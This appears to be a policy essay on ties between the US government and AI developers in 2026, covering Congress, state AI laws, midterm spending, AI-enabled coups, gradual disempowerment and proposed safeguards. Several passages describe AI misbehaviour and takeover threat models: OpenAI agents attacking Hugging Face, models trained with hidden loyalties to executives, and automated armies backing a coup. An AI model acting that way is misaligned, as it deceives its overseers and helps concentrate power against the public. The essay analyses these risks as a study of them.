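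Voters' choices are limited as well. President Trump cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Many politicians in both parties accept the idea of an AI race with China, which leaves few candidates who question the partnership.

### Secrets shared with eight people

Federal law generally requires the president to keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed. But he may limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration similarly restricted its early briefings on Stellar Wind, which was a surveillance programme, not a covert operation. The defence secretary can also limit briefings on some secret military programmes to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of four defence committees.

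Members of Congress who receive such a briefing may not discuss it with colleagues, most staff or voters. They can complain to the president or oppose the programme's funding, but they cannot publicly explain why. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. A member who did this today could still lose access to classified information or be expelled.

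Small briefings reduce the risk of leaks and include leaders of the opposition. But eight busy politicians without technical advisers would find AI a hard subject. They might approve a system to "assist analysts" without realizing it could read every message an agency held.

### What Congress did about AI in 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. House members heard testimony about Chinese theft of American models, and in September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill usually requires every senator's consent, so a single objection can stop it without a vote that would show voters where most senators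 stood.

The annual defence bill went further on military AI. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would require human operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also make the Pentagon keep records of how these weapons select targets, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted this text, which came largely from a Democratic bill. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Anthropic had insisted on limits for both weapons and surveillance. The committee did more about weapons, although surveillance is the greater danger to pluralism at home.

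The same Senate bill would restrict the Pentagon's purchases of company shares and create a board to oversee them (Williams 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, July 2026) interprets both bills partly as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. By mid-November negotiators had not agreed on a final text, and both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish work on them (Greenberg Traurig 2026, *Defense Readout*).

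### The order to contractors

Democrats will control both houses from 3 January, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to examine contracts and other financial support for private companies. In November, 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors, including Palantir, about their work for the Department of Homeland Security. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the Democrats asked about nondisclosure agreements as well as surveillance.

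On 20 November Trump signed an order that could make such questions harder to answer. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, coordinate their replies with the White House and withhold communications the White House considers privileged. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* reports that companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be suspended from future work. The White House said some leaders in Congress were "harassing private companies that contract with the federal government".

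Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to protect confidential advice, and companies may well hold some documents that the privilege covers. But the order applies to tens of thousands of businesses, and Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) reports that it covers congressional requests about any of their work for the executive branch. A developer that wanted to warn Congress about how an agency used its model would first have to alert the White House.

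Congress can subpoena the company, but may struggle to enforce the subpoena quickly. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone who defies Congress, and a civil lawsuit can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. A similar delay could last beyond the next presidential election.

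### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then tried to discourage those laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps:

- On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws also became ineligible for some federal broadband money.
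- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these steps was a law, and a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. But pressure may lead a state to change its law before any judge rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a version that the privacy group EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, because Governor Jared Polis had already expressed doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024.

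Industry has a reasonable case for one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, however, that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

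The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft in June. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes an objection from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a rewrite that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to it by the end of the month.

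### What the states require

Several large states have kept or added AI laws despite the federal pressure.

California's SB 53, which established the state's incident reporting and whistleblower protections, also requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on new models when they release them. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Another new law bars employers from letting AI alone decide whom to discipline or fire.

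New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's December order. From 1 January 2027, the act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's 2024 law on AI at work took effect three weeks after the order. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

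These laws mostly cover companies, but they can make a national partnership less secret. Once a developer has filed a report with New York, other states know what to ask for. Virginia's AI task force, for example, will request the confidential reports that companies give New York, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

### Why national fusion does not remove the states

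States elect their own officials and raise much of their own money. The president cannot dismiss a governor or order state police to carry out federal policy. The 50 state governments could therefore still pass laws and sue if the White House formed a close partnership with a developer.

States have sued companies on good terms with the administration. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas sued nine days later, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Courts have not yet decided these claims. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Texas and Florida both had Republican governments, so party loyalty to Trump did not prevent the lawsuits. In November governors of both parties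 also asked Congress to leave states room to govern how people use AI, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports.

A state attorney general normally cannot see a classified contract, and the Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations. California probably could not enforce SB 53 against a nationalized developer, but a private company with federal contracts has much less protection from state law. States could therefore still regulate developers under many kinds of close partnership with the federal government, but might lose that power if the federal government owned the developer.

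### AI money in the midterms

The AI industry funded both sides of the argument over regulation in 2026, mainly through super PACs. These political committees may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

The interest group Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which draws on Federal Election Commission records, it received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter regulation, and its organization Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta started a third group partly to oppose state regulation.

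The table shows how the two main networks fared. The spending totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which used Public First's own figure for that group's spending, so the totals are less certain than those in official filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
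| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of about 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Several of its riskier candidates lost, the most expensive being Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina on whom the network and a closely linked group had spent about $4.8 million. Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, whose race had been one of the two undecided, also lost.

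Its best-known victory came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. OpenAI employees objected to the campaign so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. In November, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

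These results are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks concentrated on primaries and largely stayed out of general elections. Some advertisements also did not mention AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for a Texas Republican that instead praised "promoting American technology investment".

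Campaign spending also did not guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. But a donor who wants to prevent a law needs fewer allies than one who wants to pass it. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Democrats can issue subpoenas without his signature, so the election may change what Congress investigates sooner than it changes the law.

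### What voters say they want

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI regulation. Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025 to choose between priorities, and 80 per cent wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup mentioned no drawback except slower development, so support might have been lower if it had also mentioned China.

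By the midterms, AI had become an election issue. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent in the same poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Because that question combined AI with data centres, the 56 per cent includes people who were mainly angry about electricity bills. Neither question covered close ties between the government and developers, and someone who favours strict rules for companies might even welcome such ties.

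### Whether companies capture the state or the state captures companies

Companies have had some success in shaping policy. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up over 60 per cent in a year, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

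A developer that wants regulation may also want to write it. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

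But companies did not control the government. Congress passed no national law to override the states, and rival donors partly offset each other. Anthropic could also finance candidates who wanted stricter rules while it fought the Pentagon in court, which suggests the government had not captured the company either.

The government's power over companies was more direct. Through the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the order to contractors, the government used its contracting to punish companies or influence what they say. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is harder to interpret. The commission demanded documents about serious incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is normal work for a regulator. But it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company had warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny.

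A company and a government can each influence the other. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November in a scandal over his links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed its decision within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia had obtained a valuable export policy from the administration, and the president had influenced who ran the company. Neither had much reason to expose the other, but Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, published records of the chip licences, and Senate Democrats promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia.

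## What happens when AI replaces officials and soldiers who could refuse

If Congress, the courts and voters all fail to stop an unlawful order, the people who have to carry it out may still refuse. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the federal tax agency, a list of Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing. A president who could use AI to choose whom to audit might not need the cooperation of an official who could refuse.

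### Why rulers depend on many people

A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the government, and workers and taxpayers to pay for both. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls this reliance on "a diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny.

American law gives people in government an extra reason to refuse illegal orders, because they can go to prison for obeying them. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the soldiers would still have a legal duty to disobey. The president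 could promise them pardons, but they would have to trust him to keep his word.

A refusal can have political consequences even if it only delays the order. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too, but the next official in line obeyed. The refusals caused a public outcry that helped force Nixon from office the following August.

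### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose carrying out an unlawful order takes 100 people, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance that all five comply is about 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

People watch one another before deciding whether to refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, each soldier concludes that the others have agreed.

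When decisions move together like this, the chance that everyone complies is higher than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose that half the time the leader looks certain to win, and each person complies with probability 0.999. The other half of the time he looks weak, and the probability is 0.901. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 100 people comply is now about 45 per cent, and the chance that all five comply is about 79 per cent. Needing five people instead of 100 still helps the leader, but it makes him less than twice as likely to succeed, rather than about 130 times as likely.

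Human refusal is therefore a weaker safeguard than the first calculation implies. But refusal can spread, because a few people who refuse publicly may convince others that the leader will lose.

Copies of one AI model could behave even more alike than soldiers do. If a thousand copies handle an order, their responses may amount to a single decision, made when the developer trained the model. Copies can still behave differently from one another. Many of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, though that does not mean they refused.

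### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the cooperation argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three risk factors:

- Loyalty to one leader: a government could openly train AI to put one person's instructions first, then use it to replace staff who might object. A president might claim that he is entitled to this as commander-in-chief, and in wartime the armed forces might be in too much of a hurry to insist on limits.
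- Hidden loyalty: a model could appear to serve the government while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims by 2025, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.
- Exclusive access: a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for political strategy, hacking or weapons design. This is more likely if the country has only one or two advanced AI projects.

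All three depend on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, when the report appeared. AI with open or hidden loyalties would also have to be widely used in the government or armed forces before it could help much.

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, "but it's very made up". He gave no time frame. He reasoned that a coup might need two unlikely steps, each with a probability of about 40 per cent, although that would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether his figure should be higher, because either a president or a company could attempt a coup.

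### A sudden coup and a gradual one

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that could fully replace soldiers would not necessarily have that loyalty. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10 per cent of the AI systems in an automated army, if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

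Close ties between government and AI developers could make a sudden coup easier for either side. If the government can dictate terms to developers, they cannot insist that military AI refuse an illegal order from the president. If the armed forces depend on one developer and cannot check its work, the developer's executives have a better chance of secretly making the software loyal to themselves. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice either danger.

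Executive aggrandizement can happen without robot soldiers or a dramatic break with the law. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With enough AI officials, a president could enforce every minor rule against his opponents and ignore the same offences by his supporters. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that AI at the tax agency could pick out political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a deliberate choice. Fusion would make this easier by giving the president both the models and the data, with no supplier in a position to object. Selective enforcement is probably a nearer danger than robot soldiers, because it needs less advanced AI and each step can look like ordinary administration.

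An unlawful policy has already run for years under a simpler kind of automation. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically demanded repayments from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, often for debts they did not owe. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints, while the automated system kept them from reaching ministers. That may be right, but officials also went ahead with the scheme after government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation.

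### Whether a government that lives on AI would resemble an oil state

Citizens can also limit a government because it needs their money. In fiscal year 2024, individual income and payroll taxes provided about 84 per cent of US federal revenue. If AI replaced most workers, much of that money would have to come from AI companies instead, and the government would have less reason to keep citizens productive or content.

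Political scientists have studied a similar problem in countries that depend on oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that often encourage democracy.

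Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that many oil states would have been autocracies without oil, so they followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They generally found that it did not, and some of their results suggested that oil helped democracy.

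Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic, but only from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. If they are right, oil's effect depends on whether the government controls the money. A president whose government owned the leading AI developers would then be closer to an oil-state ruler's position than a president who taxed them under laws passed by Congress would be.

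The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, whereas advanced AI could make most people's work less valuable.

Living standards are a poor guide to whether citizens have power. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on public jobs and services for their citizens, who still cannot vote their rulers out. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to claim that most people in oil states such as these live in "abject poverty". The proposed tax could also make the government more dependent on AI revenue, which is the problem the paper describes.

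Rulers may share wealth partly because they fear being overthrown. *From Rents to Welfare* finds that oil-rich states provide more welfare when they face subversive groups that want to take over the central government. If rulers had obedient AI that could defeat any uprising, they would lose this reason to share wealth.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Governments and economies also depend on human work, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy.

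As AI improved, companies that kept human workers would lose business to companies that replaced theirs with AI, and governments would face similar pressure to replace people. People would then have less money to spend and less power to strike. The companies that gained could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

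Citizens could lose their power this way even in a country with many independent developers. Competition makes it harder for one person to monopolize the best AI, but it also gives each company a reason to replace people quickly.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar gave an example of how little might visibly change. Americans might still vote, but for candidates whom parties had selected using biased AI from technology companies. The candidates would compete over how much money the state should hand out, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

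Hadshar argues that people may not resist this even if almost everyone would lose from it, because change may come too quickly, they may not notice it or may be distracted by other crises, and rising wealth could buy off many of those able to resist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out organized opposition and conflict, so they describe feedback that makes the process worse but not feedback that slows it down. American politics in 2026 gives this criticism some support, since several states adopted AI laws and candidates campaigned on the issue. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies' economic power would weaken it. In Jedlička's own account, the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause serious social upheaval.

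### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who could refuse, developers could train it to refuse too. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would serve its users loyally but not break the law for them. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their employer into trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues would require government AI to follow the law at least in sensitive work such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons.

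O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a prison warden who punishes an inmate by secretly stopping his medicine, which damages his eyesight. The inmate can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI warden did the same thing, the inmate might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to a "person" and the state may have immunity. Banning AI from government would avoid the problem, but they are sceptical of a general ban because they think AI could greatly improve public services and officials may need it to supervise other AI.

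Someone still has to decide what the law requires. A model that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no judge would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many disputes over limits on the executive never reach a court, especially in secret programmes, where the people affected often cannot sue.

The model could also defer to the executive branch's lawyers, whose interpretations normally bind other officials. But the attorney general approved Stellar Wind, the warrantless wiretapping programme, in 2001, so a model that deferred to him would have helped to run it. If Congress told models to ignore such opinions, the president could argue that this interfered with his constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open.

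Giving judges the final word would concentrate power in a different way, because one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every AI agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country could hear these cases first.

This proposal conflicts with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of AI. Neither would permit an illegal order, but the Pentagon wants its own officials to decide what is lawful, and a law-following model would sometimes refuse orders they consider lawful. A developer that built such a model could also be excluded from government work, because the D.C. Circuit has held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it.

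The government's objection is also practical. Suppose a military model receives a million orders, of which ten are illegal. If it refuses nine of those ten but wrongly refuses one in a thousand lawful orders, more than 99 per cent of its roughly 1,009 refusals will be mistakes. Commanders would want a way to override the model's refusals, but a leader planning a coup could use the same override. Sending each refusal to an independent human lawyer would be safer, though too slow for some military decisions.

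A model can also follow the law too strictly. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson on AXRP, noted that the United States exists because American colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson agreed that a government that automates its army partly decides in advance whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis.

Law-following AI would probably be more useful against a sudden coup than against executive aggrandizement, which happens mostly through legal steps. A human official who receives a lawful but abusive order can resign, warn the press or work slowly, but a model trained only to obey the law would carry out the order.

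## Safeguards proposed to keep government and developers apart

Law-following AI would therefore need other safeguards. Many of those proposed would work well under a president who respected them, but it is harder to find safeguards that would survive a president who wanted to remove them.

Safeguards set by executive policy are the easiest to remove. In October 2024 President Biden's administration forbade national security agencies to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, but any later president could cancel that rule without Congress. A statute is harder to remove, but the president can veto it before it becomes law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic Congress to face a "potentially chilly response" from the White House. Congress's best chance may be to attach safeguards to bills the president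 needs, such as the annual defence bill.

### Several suppliers

An agency that buys similar models from several companies can replace a supplier that fails or raises its prices. In 2019 the Pentagon instead awarded JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft alone. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump's hostility to its founder had influenced the choice. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether it had, partly because the White House limited what witnesses could say. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later divided a similar contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

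Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt proposed in 2024 to require competition for the Pentagon's large AI and cloud contracts. Dividing a contract among several companies makes it harder to favour one of them in secret, but it also makes it easier to punish one, because the others can take over its work. A president could obey such a law and still replace every supplier that refused him. The Pentagon was able to ban Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

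Buying from several companies protects their independence only if the law also limits the government's reasons for excluding one of them. The law could require officials to give written reasons and wait for a court to review them before excluding a company. Any emergency exception would need to be narrow, because the D.C. Circuit excused the government's failure to give Anthropic advance notice on the ground that a war had begun.

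### Bans on named uses

Congress could forbid agencies from using AI for particular purposes, such as mass surveillance of Americans. The European Union's AI Act similarly bans certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring. But the act exempts national security, where a ban on government surveillance would matter most.

An American precedent shows how such a ban can fail. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. The law exempted some foreign intelligence work and put the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the programme's main components had moved to a research office at the NSA under new names.

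A ban would be harder to evade if it described the prohibited activity instead of naming a programme. It would also have to define whether "surveillance" includes analysing records that an agency has bought or already holds. Otherwise the executive's own lawyers would decide that question, probably in secret.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Spending money that Congress has not provided can be a crime, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, has apparently never prosecuted anyone for it. People could enforce a ban themselves if Congress gave them a right to sue, though they would face the same problems with standing and secrecy as the nurse in Ohio.

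A congressional ban on mass domestic surveillance, even if poorly enforced, would change what developers have agreed to do. Most have reportedly accepted the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". Once such surveillance was unlawful, those contracts would not cover it, and no company would have to insist on the limit alone.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can be nearly useless if the president may extend it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such arrangements unconstitutional in 1983. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the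 two-thirds majority to override him.

An expiry date is a much stronger check when the power ends unless Congress votes to keep it, because the president cannot then preserve the power with a veto. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and most of the Defense Production Act work this way. In 2019, Senator Mike Lee proposed a similar rule for national emergencies, under which most would end after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

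An expiry clause is probably the best of the safeguards against a determined president, since he has to win a vote in Congress to keep the power. But Congress may renew it out of fear or habit. The clause should also cover orders already in force, because such orders kept Section 702 surveillance going after the law lapsed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can see more than an auditor who reads its reports. Anthropic promised in September to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. The arrangement is modeled on bank supervision in the United States, where federal examiners work full-time at the largest banks.

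In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could game the risk reports that evaluators would check.

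A president cannot dismiss a private evaluator, but the evaluator has access only as long as the company keeps its promise to provide it. Putting that access into law would make it more secure, but it would also give officials a say over who qualified. A president could then favour evaluators who never caused trouble. The White House Accord has the opposite weakness, because it lets companies choose their own auditors.

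Evaluators inside a company may also learn little about how an agency uses its models on a classified network. Government testers could examine that use, but they might not check for every danger. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the executive branch has "every incentive to catch" a model that secretly favours its developer. It has less incentive to catch one that favours the president.

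The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has a head whom the president cannot fire. It could test the government's models for loyalty to the president as well as to the developer. It could not order an agency to stop using a model, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of this office. But it could report its findings to Congress and, where secrecy allowed, to the public.

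### Publishing how agencies use AI

In 2020, Trump ordered most federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress passed a similar requirement two years later. The 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses. The lists help reporters and members of Congress ask specific questions, but they largely omit military and intelligence work.

The president cannot repeal the duty, but agencies can describe a system so vaguely that the entry is useless. The law would be stronger if it penalized missing or misleading entries, such as by freezing the system's funding.

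Secret uses of AI need a different kind of disclosure, such as published totals. Agencies already publish the number of foreigners they target under Section 702 without naming them. They could also publish how many Americans' records their AI models had analysed and how often a person had checked the result. These totals would miss anything that agencies did not record, as apparently happened with the search filters. An inspector would therefore need access to the computer logs, but the president can dismiss inspectors general.

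### The licensing dilemma

The public depends on the developer's judgement if the government cannot stop a dangerous model, but the power to stop any model gives the president a new way to punish a developer. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays whose different arguments both lead to this problem.

Amodei's essay outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the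 next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

He had made an earlier version of the proposal in June. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), it limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk and asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The four risks were cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three.

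OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

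Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes such limits as something for AI laboratories to agree on. An agreement among companies gives the president no new power over them. But a company could leave the agreement when following it became expensive, and competitors who jointly decide how fast to improve their products may face antitrust suits.

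Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials with power over it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep competitors out.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, which answers part of this second objection. A start-up would be exempt until it began to catch up, but compliance could then take a larger share of its income than of its rivals'. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer earning $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its income on it, while one earning $500 million would spend 10 per cent. If such costs reduced the number of developers, fewer companies would be able to refuse the government.

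### The power that already exists

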